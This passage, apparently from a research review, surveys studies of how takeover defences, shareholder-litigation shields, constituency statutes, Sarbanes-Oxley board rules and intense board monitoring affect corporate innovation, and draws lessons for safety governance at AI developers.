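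More patents did not usually mean a more valuable company. Chemmanur and Tian measured value by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets. Adding defences was associated with a lower value at companies with few or no patents, and with a higher value only at companies that filed more than about 48 patents a year, roughly the top 7%. This analysis doesn't use the close votes, so it is weaker evidence that the defences caused the differences in value.

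Investors seem to dislike most defences. Cuñat and Gine, in *The Vote Is Cast*, applied the close-vote method to governance proposals at large US companies and found that share prices rose by 1.3% on the day a proposal passed, along with signs of better long-term performance. These findings need not contradict the patent result, because most companies invent little and have little research to lose.

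### A takeover fight over sandpaper

In March 1990, the British company BTR offered to buy Norton, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and industrial ceramics, at 50% above its share price a month earlier. Norton had a poison pill, so BTR also asked shareholders to replace the directors at the coming annual meeting. Norton's managers asked the state legislature for help, and in April it passed a law that gave every company incorporated in Massachusetts a staggered board. Workers burned British flags, and the governor compared the bid to the British invasion during the Revolutionary War. Less than two weeks after he signed the law, Norton agreed to a higher offer from a French company.

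*Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) recounts this episode because it made the law a good natural experiment. Norton's managers had asked for protection, but most other companies received it only because of Norton's troubles. The protection was also strong. A hostile buyer can normally replace the whole board at one annual meeting, but against a staggered board it must win two elections at least a year apart, while the old managers stay in charge and can look for another buyer.

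The law let boards opt out, and 16 of the 57 affected companies in the study did so. Daines and colleagues still count them as protected, because a board could opt back in at any time, as one did when a buyer appeared. Shareholders, by contrast, had to wait two years before they could vote to opt out, and then needed more than a simple majority.

### More patents at research-heavy companies

Daines and colleagues matched each of the 57 companies with two companies without staggered boards, from other states but in the same industry and similar in size, age and ratio of book to market value. They excluded Delaware companies, which tend to be larger. They then compared how the two groups changed between 1984–1990 and 1991–1997. The affected companies were fairly small and young, with average assets of $375 million, and about half were in information technology.

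The table gives the estimated effects of the law. A company counts as "innovating" if it was younger than the median US listed company or in the top fifth for R&D spending as a share of sales. The last column includes only the innovating companies that stock analysts followed.

| Outcome | All companies | Innovating | Innovating and followed by analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D plus capital spending | +9.4% | +13.2% | +18.8% |
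| Patents | +10.1% | +13.0% | +23.1% |
| Patents weighted by citations | +33.2% | +35.9% | +50.7% |
| Company value (Tobin's Q) | +14.3% | +17.7% | +25.3% |

These figures are changes in logarithms, which Daines and colleagues read as percentages. That understates the larger changes: the 50.7% is about 66%. The spending figure combines R&D with spending on factories and equipment, so it doesn't show how much R&D alone rose.

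Citation-weighted patents rose by much more than the plain count, so the companies were not just filing more trivial patents. A measure of originality, based on how many different fields a patent draws on, rose by about 2%, but only among the companies in the last column. Return on assets rose by about 1.6 percentage points, although that estimate is only weakly significant. These increases are the opposite of what we would expect if managers had wanted a quiet life.

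The larger effects at companies that analysts followed fit Stein's account. The contrast between innovating and non-innovating companies is weaker evidence for it. The value of non-innovating companies rose by a statistically insignificant 4%, but they make up less than a quarter of the observations. The difference between the two groups is about 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so it could be due to chance.

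The study's main weakness is that it rests on 57 companies in one state, where something else may have changed after 1990. Daines and colleagues therefore tested 33 Massachusetts companies that the law did not affect because they already had staggered boards or shares with unequal votes. The value of these companies did not rise relative to that of similar companies elsewhere, which is evidence against a general Massachusetts boom. But only ten were in information technology, and for those ten the data cannot rule out a rise as large as the main effect.

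Another problem with the patent results is that the affected companies were already filing about 20% more patents than their matches before the law, after allowing for size, spending and other characteristics. The two groups were more alike in value, with Daines and colleagues showing similar levels and trends before 1990. If companies that patented heavily were pulling ahead in the 1990s anyway, some of the gains attributed to the law would have happened without it.

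### Whether shareholders lost

When the law passed, shareholders in the affected companies lost money. In *The Massachusetts Classified Board Law*, Swartz (1998) found that the law reduced share values by 16 percentage points at companies with no antitakeover provisions in their charters. Companies with golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs in a takeover, did 23% better than those without. Perhaps investors expected executives with a generous payoff to use the new defence less.

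Daines and colleagues also find that share prices fell when the law passed. They suggest that takeover law was changing fast and that investors took years to learn what staggered boards were worth. As support, they report that $100 invested across the affected companies in May 1990 would have grown to $420 by the end of 1997, compared with $381 for the matched companies.

But that calculation starts after the fall. If the affected shares had first lost 16%, an investor with $100 in them before the law would have ended up with about $353, less than $381. The two studies use different samples, so this is only a rough check. Still, it shows that a company can invest and invent more after gaining a staggered board while its original shareholders end up worse off, because they lost the chance to sell quickly at a high price.

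The wider dispute over staggered boards has followed a similar course. Bebchuk and Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards were worth less. Cremers, Litov and Sepe, using data from 1978 to 2015, instead found that companies gained value after adopting a staggered board and lost value after dropping one, especially if they were innovative. Two of them explain these findings in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

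Amihud, Schmid and Solomon reproduced both results in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*. The estimated harm, however, disappeared when they accounted for a company's other takeover defences. The estimated benefit came from a method that assumes each company's unmeasured traits stayed fixed for 23 years, and it disappeared when they split that period in two. They conclude that staggered boards have no significant effect on average, but help some companies and hurt others.

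Cremers and colleagues also studied the Massachusetts law and found that companies in the state gained value. But Daines and colleagues point out that, in that study, the companies that received a staggered board from the law did not gain more than the others. This would be expected if something other than the law had raised the value of all of them. Daines and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to their own closer matching by industry and use of smaller companies for comparison. They may be right, but it is concerning that the two teams disagree about which companies benefited from the same law.

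A company's size may explain some of the disagreement. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2011) used two Delaware court rulings from 2010 as natural experiments. The first weakened staggered boards and the second restored them. The paper concluded that investors believe staggered boards reduce a company's value. According to Daines and colleagues, later work traced this result to large companies, such as those worth more than $1 billion. In their own analysis of a broader set of companies, a staggered board was associated with an 11% higher value at young, small companies that were hard for outsiders to assess, and a 3% lower value at other companies.

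In an interview with Andrews (2022), *Should Tech Companies Make It Harder to Fire the CEO?*, Daines suggests that the protection could expire as a company matures, and says shareholders in large companies should be sceptical when managers ask to be left alone. A frontier AI developer may be as young as the companies that gained in Massachusetts, but it is far bigger, so it is hard to say whether it belongs with them or with the large companies.

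### Directors who can lose their seats

If insulation encourages invention, removing it should reduce invention. Hsu, Lü and colleagues (2024) tested this on directors in *Director Job Security and Corporate Innovation*. Most directors run unopposed, and under the traditional rule the candidate with the most votes wins, so a single vote is enough to elect them. Under majority voting, a director needs more votes for than against. Between 2006 and 2013, ten US states and the District of Columbia passed laws that let shareholders adopt majority voting and stopped boards from reversing the change.

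In 2008, an independent director of Quest Software, a Californian company, lost his seat with 47.9 million votes for him and 49.7 million against. An independent director has no job at the company and no material business or family tie to it. Counting only such defeats understates the effect, because a director who expects to lose may leave before the vote. After the laws, the link between a poor return on assets and directors' departures became 151% stronger.

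Hsu and colleagues compared companies incorporated in states with and without such laws from 2003 to 2018. The laws reduced patents by 6.7% and citations by 7.8%. The study classed a patent as exploratory if at least 80% of the earlier patents it cited were ones the company had neither owned nor cited in the previous five years. Exploratory patents fell by 5.2%, while exploitative patents, which build mostly on what the company already knows, did not change significantly.

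Manso's model predicts a similar result when a board punishes early failure, though here the directors fear for their own positions. R&D spending also fell by 0.2% of assets, from an average of 5.2%, and companies became less likely to miss analysts' profit forecasts. Patents declined even at companies where no director left, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to reduce patenting.

The decline was about 10% where a company's large investors had little experience of innovative companies, and about 3.5% where they had more. It was roughly twice as large under chief executives who were new to the industry and presumably relied more on the board's advice. Hsu and colleagues found no difference in the decline between companies with more and less entrenched managers. They infer that insecure directors gave more cautious advice rather than watching managers more closely.

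The laws allowed majority voting without requiring it. By 2013, about 90% of the 500 largest listed companies had adopted it or a similar policy, including some that no such law covered. This made covered and uncovered companies more alike, so the estimated effect is probably too small. A bigger concern is that Delaware, California and Florida all passed their laws in 2006, shortly before a financial crisis that may have hit their companies differently. Hsu and colleagues allow for shocks to each company's home region and get similar results when they exclude Delaware, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

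The finding about experienced investors is the most relevant to safety oversight, because it suggests that well-informed overseers discourage research less, even when they can dismiss people. But these investors were judging whether research would be profitable, not whether it was dangerous, as a safety overseer would.

### Why the statewide results differ

Atanassov found that antitakeover laws reduced patents, while these three studies suggest that protection increases them. The simplest explanation is that business combination laws, unlike staggered boards, gave managers little protection. If so, the fact that Atanassov's result disappears under closer examination is little evidence of what strong protection does. But this explanation does not account for the fall in patents after states passed poison pill laws, since the pill is a strong defence.

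The studies also cover different companies. Atanassov averaged over companies of every kind, including many whose managers may have needed pressure to innovate. The Massachusetts sample has many young technology companies, and the close votes show a loss only in opaque companies and competitive industries. Protection could therefore encourage invention in these companies and discourage it elsewhere, so the average effect would depend on the mix of companies in the sample.

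The U-shaped relationship between takeover pressure and innovation that Sapra and colleagues proposed could also reconcile the results. One weak law might leave a company under moderate pressure, where innovation is lowest, while a staggered board and a poison pill together might remove nearly all the pressure. This explanation is untested because none of the three newer studies measures how much pressure a company faced initially.

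Some of the results may also be wrong. The close-vote estimate is the least reliable, because it is implausibly large and disappears in the closest votes. The Massachusetts estimate is more plausible in size but comes from a single state. The director study covers far more companies and finds a modest effect on the kind of research that should, in theory, suffer. Based on these results together, shielding the leaders of a research-heavy company from its shareholders is unlikely to greatly reduce invention and fairly likely to increase it a little. An AI developer could therefore probably protect leaders who hold back a dangerous model without making its researchers less inventive, though the delay itself might still be costly.

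## Laws that shield directors from shareholder claims

Shareholders can sue directors as well as vote them out. From the 1980s onwards, many US states passed laws that weakened the threat of lawsuits. Universal demand laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. Constituency statutes let directors weigh the interests of workers, customers and the public, which helps them answer shareholders who complain about lost profit. Both are forms of managerial insulation, but constituency statutes also change whose interests a board may serve, so they resemble safety oversight more than takeover defences do.

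### Asking the board to sue itself

Directors owe their legal duties to the company, so in principle only the company can sue them for neglecting those duties. Since the directors run the company, they would have to sue themselves. Courts therefore allow derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

The shareholder must normally ask the board to act first. Boards almost always refuse, and courts usually respect the refusal, so shareholders prefer to argue that asking would be futile. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018) gives the example of Tesla, whose share price fell in 2013 after several of its cars caught fire. A shareholder sued without asking the board, arguing that its members were "antagonistic to this lawsuit". Universal demand laws abolish this futility exception. Georgia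 and Michigan passed the first ones in 1989, and 23 states had them by 2005.

Manso's two-period example shows why the threat of a lawsuit might discourage a manager from trying a new method. If one success is worth 1, a manager with a secure job gains 0.02 by trying the new method. Its probability of failing at first is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the known method. If a first failure brings a lawsuit, trying the new method adds a tenth of the lawsuit's cost to her expected losses, so she stops trying it if a lawsuit would cost her more than a fifth of what one success is worth. Insurance usually pays the settlement, but her reputation can still suffer.

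### More exploration from the same number of patents

Lin and colleagues followed 4,526 listed US companies from 1976 to 2006 and compared those incorporated in states with and without a universal demand law. Like Bertrand and Mullainathan, they also allowed for conditions in each company's home state. The table shows their main results.

| Outcome | Yearly average | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
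| R&D spending, as a share of assets | 7.9% | About +1 percentage point |
| All patents | 10.8 | No significant change |
| Patents based mostly on knowledge new to the company | 1.5 | +9.7% to +11.7% |
| Patents in technical classes new to the company | 0.87 | +6.6% to +7.4% |
| Patents among the most-cited 10% of their class and year | 0.96 | +3.2% to +3.7% |

Patents in familiar classes did not change significantly, so these companies seem to have shifted towards exploration. This fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that exploratory patents fell when directors became easier to vote out. But the changes are small in absolute terms. The average company had 0.87 patents a year in new classes, so a 7% rise means about one extra patent every 16 years.

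The effect was larger in industries with volatile share prices, where shareholders sue more often. R&D there rose by 2.2 percentage points of assets, but did not change significantly in industries with steadier share prices. We would expect this pattern if fear of lawsuits had been holding research back, but also if something else had favoured technology companies in the adopting states, since those companies tend to have volatile shares.

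The published version of the study, which appeared in Management Science in 2021, adds a matched sample and reaches the same conclusions.

### Whether the laws reduced lawsuits

All of this assumes that the laws made suits less likely. Lin and colleagues found that the number of derivative suits fell by 18% to 21% after a state passed such a law. But their data on suits begin in 2000, and only five states passed one after that.

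Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, collected derivative suits from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on them. Toynbee (2021), who worked on the study, explains why in a summary with the same title. If the board refuses a shareholder's demand, the shareholder can still argue in court that the refusal was improper. Not every state enforces the demand requirement, and most states adopted it as part of a general revision of their company law. Derivative suits were also rare in these states both before and after the laws.

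Derivative suits are rare. Lin and colleagues found about 500 nationwide between 2000 and 2013, or 36 a year. States that eventually passed a law account for 17.7% of their sample, so if suits were spread evenly, companies in all those states together would have faced about six a year. A drop of a fifth would have spared them roughly one suit a year. It is hard to believe that this made companies raise their R&D by an eighth.

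Managers might still have felt safer, regardless of whether the number of lawsuits changed. Donelson and colleagues looked for signs of this in accounting, disclosure, executive pay and governance. They found some changes, but these disappeared under slight adjustments to the method, and several had begun before the laws passed. They did not test patents, so Lin and colleagues' result could be real, though its cause would be unclear.

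The comparison group is another concern, because it consists largely of companies incorporated in Delaware, which never passed a universal demand law. A company that incorporates in Delaware rather than in its home state often has national investors and ambitions. Lin and colleagues control for fixed differences between companies and find no sign that the two groups were diverging before the laws. But they follow companies for up to 15 years after a law, and in that time the two groups could easily have diverged for other reasons.

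### A disputed cost

If shareholder suits discipline managers, laws that make suing harder should hurt companies. Appel (2019), in *Governance by Litigation*, found that after states passed universal demand laws, companies adopted more provisions that entrench managers and performed worse. Together with Lin and colleagues' results, this would mean that the laws led to more exploration but also weaker management.

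The entrenchment half of that finding has not held up. Ahn, Patatoukas and Davidoff Solomon (2025), in *Universal Demand Laws Did Not Increase Management Entrenchment*, traced it to a problem with dates. Appel's data came from surveys two or three years apart, so a poison pill adopted a year before a law could appear to come after it. Of 110 affected companies, 20 seemed to have become more entrenched. Ahn and colleagues looked up the actual dates and found that 13 of the 20 had acted before the law. With the dates corrected, the effect in Appel's own analysis was indistinguishable from zero.

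The 20 companies had trailed the stock market by as much as 38% over the two years before they adopted the provisions. They probably adopted them to protect themselves, because their low share prices might attract a buyer. Half of the 20 were in Pennsylvania, as Davidoff Solomon, Ahn and Patatoukas (2022) note in *Identifying Corporate Governance Effects*, so even the original pattern depended heavily on one state.

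This correction makes the laws look less harmful, but it removes one of the few signs that they affected how boards behaved. The correction doesn't directly address the decline in performance.

A similar dispute concerns corporate opportunity waivers, which let directors pursue business opportunities they would otherwise have to offer to the company first. Fich, Harford and Tran (2023) argued that laws allowing these waivers reduced innovation. *Corporate Opportunity Waiver Laws Did Not Produce Disloyal Managers* (Geng, Hau and Liu, 2026) re-examined the regressions and found that more than 90% of them did not replicate with the correct samples and methods. So the evidence that legal shields reduce innovation is at least as fragile as the evidence that they increase it.

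### Class actions and successful inventors

Technology executives complain more about securities class actions than about derivative suits. In a securities class action, shareholders sue directly, usually claiming that the company misled them and that they lost money when the truth came out and the share price fell. The chief executive of Silicon Graphics, a computer maker, told a congressional hearing that shareholder suits were an "uncontrolled tax on innovation".

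In 1999, the federal appeals court for the western states made class actions harder to bring. *Courting innovation* (Houston, Hassan and Karim, 2021) found that companies based in those states then produced significantly more innovation than companies elsewhere. It also found that the increase was larger at high-tech companies and in competitive industries, and largest where the risk of a suit had been greatest. But the western states include California and Washington, and the ruling came at the height of the dot-com boom, so high-tech companies there might have pulled ahead that year even without the ruling.

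Kempf and Spalt found in *Attracting the Sharks* (2023) that low-quality class actions disproportionately hit companies with valuable innovations. A plausible reason is that a valuable discovery raises the share price, which can then fall further. Since damages depend on the size of the fall, the company becomes a more profitable target for lawyers even if it has done nothing wrong.

Such a suit penalizes success, as banning a method that has just worked would, but on a smaller scale. It does damage because lawyers who choose defendants by the size of a fall in the share price will often sue managers who were not careless. A safety overseer who examined the work itself could avoid that mistake.

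### Permission to serve other people

Constituency statutes, among the antitakeover laws of the 1980s, let directors refuse a bid that offered shareholders a high price but threatened employees' jobs. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983. *Institutional Investing When Shareholders Are Not Supreme* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2015) counts 33 jurisdictions with one. New Jersey's statute, which is typical, lets directors consider how a decision affects employees, suppliers, creditors, customers and the local community, as well as shareholders.

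In *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation*, Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) compared companies incorporated in states with and without these statutes. MIT News reports that patents rose by at least 6.4% after a statute passed, and that citations per patent, a measure of quality, rose by at least 6.3%.

Their explanation starts with employees, who do most of the inventing. Someone who expects to lose her job if an experiment fails will avoid risky experiments. If directors can put her security ahead of this year's profit, she has less to fear, and the company can wait longer for results. This applies Manso's idea of tolerating early failure to laboratory staff rather than the chief executive. Flammer and Kacperczyk also found larger effects in industries that sell to consumers and in those that pollute more, where directors have more reason to consider people other than shareholders.

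This explanation works only if the statutes changed what boards did, which lawyers dispute. Almost all of the statutes allow directors to consider other groups without requiring it, and an employee whose interests the board ignored cannot sue. According to a note by the law firm Robins Kaplan, some people think the statutes have done little even for directors, partly because Delaware doesn't have one.

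Geczy and colleagues are more positive, having collected the court decisions that cite the statutes and concluded that judges did use them to widen directors' discretion. But directors already had much of that discretion. Even in Delaware, a board may consider other groups if doing so is reasonably connected to shareholders' interests. That freedom ends when the board decides to sell the company, because it must then get shareholders the best price. A constituency statute therefore makes the most difference during a sale, and nine of the 33 statutes apply only to takeovers.

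Boards selling their companies seem to have made little use of constituency statutes. ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020) describes a study of sales to private equity firms, which often cut costs after buying a company. Directors won substantial benefits for shareholders and themselves, but the contracts gave other groups very little protection. The researchers conclude that the statutes did not deliver what was promised. If employees could see this, it is unclear why the statutes would have made them feel secure enough to take more risks.

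The statutes may have worked by discouraging takeover bids, which would protect employees without any director having to defend them. If so, Flammer and Kacperczyk measured the effect of weaker takeover pressure. Their result then belongs with the others on takeover defences, and the same doubts about using state laws as experiments apply. The size of the rise, about 6%, is believable, but the evidence doesn't show that concern for employees or the public caused it.

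### The nearest precedent for a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Constituency statutes are the closest historical match to this structure because they changed the purposes a board could pursue, whereas a staggered board only makes directors harder to remove. The statutes also covered hundreds of listed companies at once, so researchers can measure what happened. When Geczy and colleagues wrote, benefit corporations were all still privately owned, and there was little data on them.

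| | Constituency statute | Benefit corporation law |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's interests | Directors may consider them | Directors must consider them |
| Companies covered | Usually all those incorporated in the state | Only those that choose the form |
| Reporting | None | Regular reports on the public benefit |
| Who can enforce the wider duty | Nobody | Shareholders |

Allowing directors to consider groups other than shareholders is very different from requiring them to, and ordinary companies have almost no experience with a requirement. Connecticut's constituency statute originally imposed one, but the state changed "shall" to "may" in 2010.

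Even under a benefit corporation law, people the company might harm cannot sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the public. Only shareholders can, and in Delaware they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company. Shareholders who sue to make directors give the public more weight will usually be acting against their own financial interest. In practice, benefit corporation status is better at protecting directors who want to hold back a dangerous model than at forcing reluctant directors to do so.

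Investors appear to tolerate that protection. Geczy and colleagues examined pension funds and endowments, which are not allowed to sacrifice returns for other goals and so had the most reason to avoid companies under constituency statutes. These funds did not reduce their holdings in such companies after the statutes passed. This is mildly encouraging for an AI developer that must raise large sums for computing. But the funds may have stayed because they expected directors to keep serving shareholders, and they might react differently to a board that gave up a year's revenue for safety.

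### Suing directors who never asked about safety

Shareholders can already sue directors over one kind of safety failure. The Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case about illegal payments to doctors, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Directors breach it if they set up no system for learning about serious problems or knowingly ignore what their system reveals. The judge in that case called a claim like this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, because shareholders have to show bad faith rather than just poor judgment.

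For years, courts dismissed most such claims early, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a claim about safety go ahead. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received warnings about contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The company argued that it had followed government rules and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

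Boeing's shareholders brought a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. A Delaware court allowed the case to proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers then paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle it. Neither case reached a trial, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

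For an AI developer whose business is building and selling models, a dangerous fault in a model looks as central as listeria was to Blue Bell. But food and aircraft safety are heavily regulated, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk when the company broke no law. A Caremark claim about AI would therefore be stronger where a statute sets safety requirements for the developer.

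### What the lawsuit evidence implies for safety

A universal demand law would obstruct a Caremark suit, because a Caremark suit is a derivative suit. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, shareholders sued without first asking the board to sue, and persuaded the court that asking would have been futile. Under a universal demand law, they would have had to ask and then challenge the refusal. A constituency statute gives directors an answer to the complaint that they sacrificed profit, but it does not excuse a board that ignored safety. An AI developer that wants to protect cautious directors should therefore prefer a constituency statute, since a universal demand law also protects careless ones.

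Even if Lin and colleagues' results are right, they don't show that enforcing safety through shareholder suits would discourage exploration. Toynbee notes that derivative suits that don't concern financial reporting are mostly about excessive pay, bad mergers and deals with insiders, so the results provide little evidence about suits over safety. Also, the lawsuit in the two-period example followed failure, whereas a Caremark claim depends on whether the board watched for danger. A board that sets up a safety committee, reads its reports and acts on them has a good defence whether or not the research succeeds, so the threat of a suit gives managers no reason to choose the safer project.

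The threat of a lawsuit might still slow research if nervous directors demanded a review of every experiment. Nobody has measured whether boards did this after *Marchand*, or whether their companies became less inventive. Boards might also respond with paperwork, because minutes that record a discussion of safety are useful in court even if the discussion changed nothing.

Shareholder suits are a weak way to enforce safety. They come after the harm, and any money recovered goes to the company, so injured users have to bring their own claims. The usual sanction is a settlement that insurers pay, and shareholders have little to sue over unless the harm also cost the company money. If a model injured many people without hurting its developer's finances, the Caremark duty would give those people nothing, and shareholders might see no reason to sue.

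## Sarbanes-Oxley: independent boards, monitoring committees and audited controls

The Caremark duty leaves each board to decide how to monitor its company for problems. Congress limited that discretion for listed companies in 2002, when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act and the stock exchange rules that followed put more independent directors on boards, gave those directors more monitoring duties, and required outside auditors to examine companies' internal controls. Most of the state laws of the 1980s and 1990s reduced pressure on managers, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley added oversight, which is closer to what stronger safety governance would do at an AI developer.

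### What the rules required

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require each listed company to have a majority of independent directors on its board. The act itself allows only independent directors to sit on the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight* explains, the committee must appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor and maintain procedures to protect whistle-blowers. The exchanges gave independent directors similar control over the committees that set executives' pay and nominate new directors.

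Section 404 of the act concerns internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in a company's accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. The section requires the company to document and test these controls, its managers to publish an assessment of them, and the outside auditor to check that assessment.

| Rule | What it requires | Nearest equivalent in safety oversight |
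|---|---|---|
| Majority-independent board | Outsiders hold most seats | A board that executives cannot outvote on safety |
| Independent committees | No executives on the audit committee | A safety committee without executives |
| Section 404 | An outside auditor checks financial controls | An outside audit of safety procedures |

All three rules protect investors, so the equivalents in the last column are similar in form but not in purpose.

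### More patents in familiar fields

Many companies already had independent majorities in 2002, so the exchange rules changed little for them. Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, compared these companies with companies that had to add independent directors, using data on 713 firms from 1996 to 2006. Patents at the affected companies rose by 20% to 30% relative to the others, and citations to their patents rose by 40% to 60%. R&D spending did not change.

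The details are less encouraging. The extra citations went mainly to patents in the middle of the citation distribution, and the numbers of uncited and highly cited patents did not change significantly. The affected companies also did more of their work in areas of technology they already knew and where many other inventors were active, which is exploitation in the terms of Manso's model.

Suppose a company used to file ten patents a year, of which two were never cited, seven received a middling number of citations and one was a great success. If its patents rise by 25% and all the new ones are middling, it now files 12.5, and the share that are either uncited or great successes falls from 30% to 24%, though it still has one great success a year. For capability progress, the number of breakthroughs matters more than their share of the total. Balsmeier and colleagues did not find that this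 number fell, but they cannot rule out a fall, because highly cited patents are so rare that a moderate drop is hard to detect.

The patent count rose within a year. Research usually takes longer than that to produce anything worth patenting, and these companies weren't spending more on it, so the new directors can hardly have caused that many new inventions. More likely, the companies began to patent work they had already done. A lawyer can write an application for a finished invention in a few months, and a director with no technical background can check whether the patent count is rising.

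Patenting old work doesn't explain why citations rose faster than patents. If the companies had merely started patenting inventions they once thought not worth protecting, average citations per patent should have fallen, but going by the figures, the average rose by roughly a fifth. The move into crowded fields may explain this, because a patent in a crowded field has more later patents that could cite it.

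Companies that still lacked an independent majority in 2002 may have been unusual in other ways. For example, if more of them had a founding family on the board, the technology crash of 2000 and 2001 could have affected them differently. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley* (2017) describes clean evidence on the average effect of requiring independent boards as "limited and contested".

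Still, the result resembles what Hsu and colleagues found when majority voting made directors easier to remove. In both cases, familiar work made up a larger share of patents, but only Hsu and colleagues found that exploratory work declined. This may be because majority voting threatened directors with removal, while the exchange rules only changed who the directors were.

### Managers who were too cautious

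Lu and Wang (2018), in *Managerial conservatism, board independence and corporate innovation*, studied the same reform and also found that independent boards increased innovation, mainly at companies that were large, carried more debt, faced less competition or worked in non-technical industries. They argue that managers at these companies are more likely to be too cautious. Debt would make managers cautious because a failed project could bankrupt the company and leave them without a job. Where competition is weak, no rival will overtake them if they do little.

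They suggest that pay was part of the mechanism, because companies with more independent boards gave executives more shares and, especially, more stock options. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, say $100, and is worthless if the market price ends up lower. Suppose a safe project would leave the share price at $105, and a risky one would take it to either $75 or $135 with equal probability. The average price is $105 either way, but the option pays $5 under the safe project and $17.50 on average under the risky one. A manager who holds options therefore has a reason to choose the risky project.

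If this is right, independent directors encouraged innovation partly by rewarding risk, not only by watching managers more closely. A safety committee is unlikely to want to pay managers to take more risk, so it probably wouldn't bring this benefit. Frontier AI developers are also unlikely to gain much because, although they are large, they work in a highly technical industry with close competitors, where Lu and Wang found little benefit.

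Evidence from other countries conflicts with the American results. Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021) examined governance reforms in 40 countries and found that companies invested more in R&D afterwards, with the largest increases in high-tech industries and the health sector. Reforms that introduced independent audit committees or independent boards had more effect than other reforms. In the American studies, Balsmeier and colleagues found no change in R&D, and Lu and Wang found that the gains were in non-technical industries.

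One possible explanation is that investors in some of these countries trusted companies less to begin with, so the reforms made it easier to raise money for research. The American companies also produced more patents without spending more, while spending elsewhere may have risen more than output.

### Directors who spend their time checking

When only independent directors may sit on the main committees, they can end up with a lot of committee work. If a nine-person board has five independent directors and three such committees of three members each, those five must fill nine seats. If they share the work evenly, four sit on two committees and one sits on one. With nine independent directors, each would need to sit on only one.

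*The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) defines a board as monitoring intensely if a majority of its independent directors serve on at least two of the audit, pay and nominating committees. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the share of companies with such a board in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, rose from 48% in 2000 to 65% in 2004. In a sample of 40 large companies, the total number of meetings held by the three committees also rose, from an average of 12 in 2000 to 19 in 2011.

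Boards that monitored intensely were better at disciplining executives. Between 1998 and 2006, they were more likely than other boards to replace the chief executive after poor results. They also granted less excess pay, and managers at their companies manipulated earnings less. But these companies invested less in R&D and received fewer patents, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports that fewer of those patents were influential. The companies also made worse acquisitions and had lower stock market valuations.

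Faleye and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that directors have limited time, so time spent on the accounts leaves less for advising on strategy. The second is that a chief executive who sees the board as a judge rather than a supporter will retreat to routine projects with safe outcomes. The second is the familiar fear of dismissal, but the first doesn't depend on that fear and would apply to any new duty that a board gives the same few directors.

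Some of the evidence supports the explanation that monitoring takes up directors' time. An early draft of *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) estimated that intense monitoring lowered a company's value by about 2 percentage points if its business was simple and about 12 if it was complex and needed more advice. Companies with larger boards, which can spread the work, lost less value. Companies were also worth more when some independent directors sat on none of the three monitoring committees, but only if those directors had served for more than a year and so knew the business. The draft also quotes a survey by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles, in which 84% of directors said they were, at least to some extent, spending more time on monitoring and less on strategy.

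These findings are mainly correlations. Companies choose which directors sit on which committees, and their circumstances may affect that choice. A mature manufacturer with little research to discuss can have its directors spend their time on the accounts, and a company already in trouble may increase monitoring in response. Either would produce a link between intense monitoring and weak innovation even if monitoring did no harm. In the 2009 draft, the link between intense monitoring and lower value remains after several statistical adjustments for this problem.

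Balsmeier and colleagues found more patents at companies that the exchanges forced to bring in independent directors. Faleye and colleagues found fewer patents under intense monitoring, which depends on how much committee work each independent director does. The two results are compatible because adding several outsiders doesn't necessarily increase the load on each, and may even reduce it. If the results did conflict, the one from the forced change would deserve more weight because it is better evidence.

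An AI developer's board may form a safety committee, as OpenAI's has. If directors' limited time is the explanation, filling that committee with directors who already run the audit and pay committees may weaken both their advice and their safety work. The harm should be small if the board recruits new directors instead.

### What a manager tells a strict board

A board depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows about the company. In Adams and Ferreira's model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), a chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the information also helps the board monitor her and interfere with her plans. If she expects a lot of interference, she tells the board less.

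Suppose a chief executive knows of a flaw in a project she favours. The board's advice on fixing it would be worth 2 to her, but she would lose 10 if the board took over the decision.

| | Friendly board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of overruling her if she hides the flaw | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of overruling her if she reveals it | 15% | 40% |
| Expected cost to her of revealing it | 0.10 × 10 = 1 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 |
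| Value to her of the advice | 2 | 2 |
| Her decision | Reveals it | Hides it |

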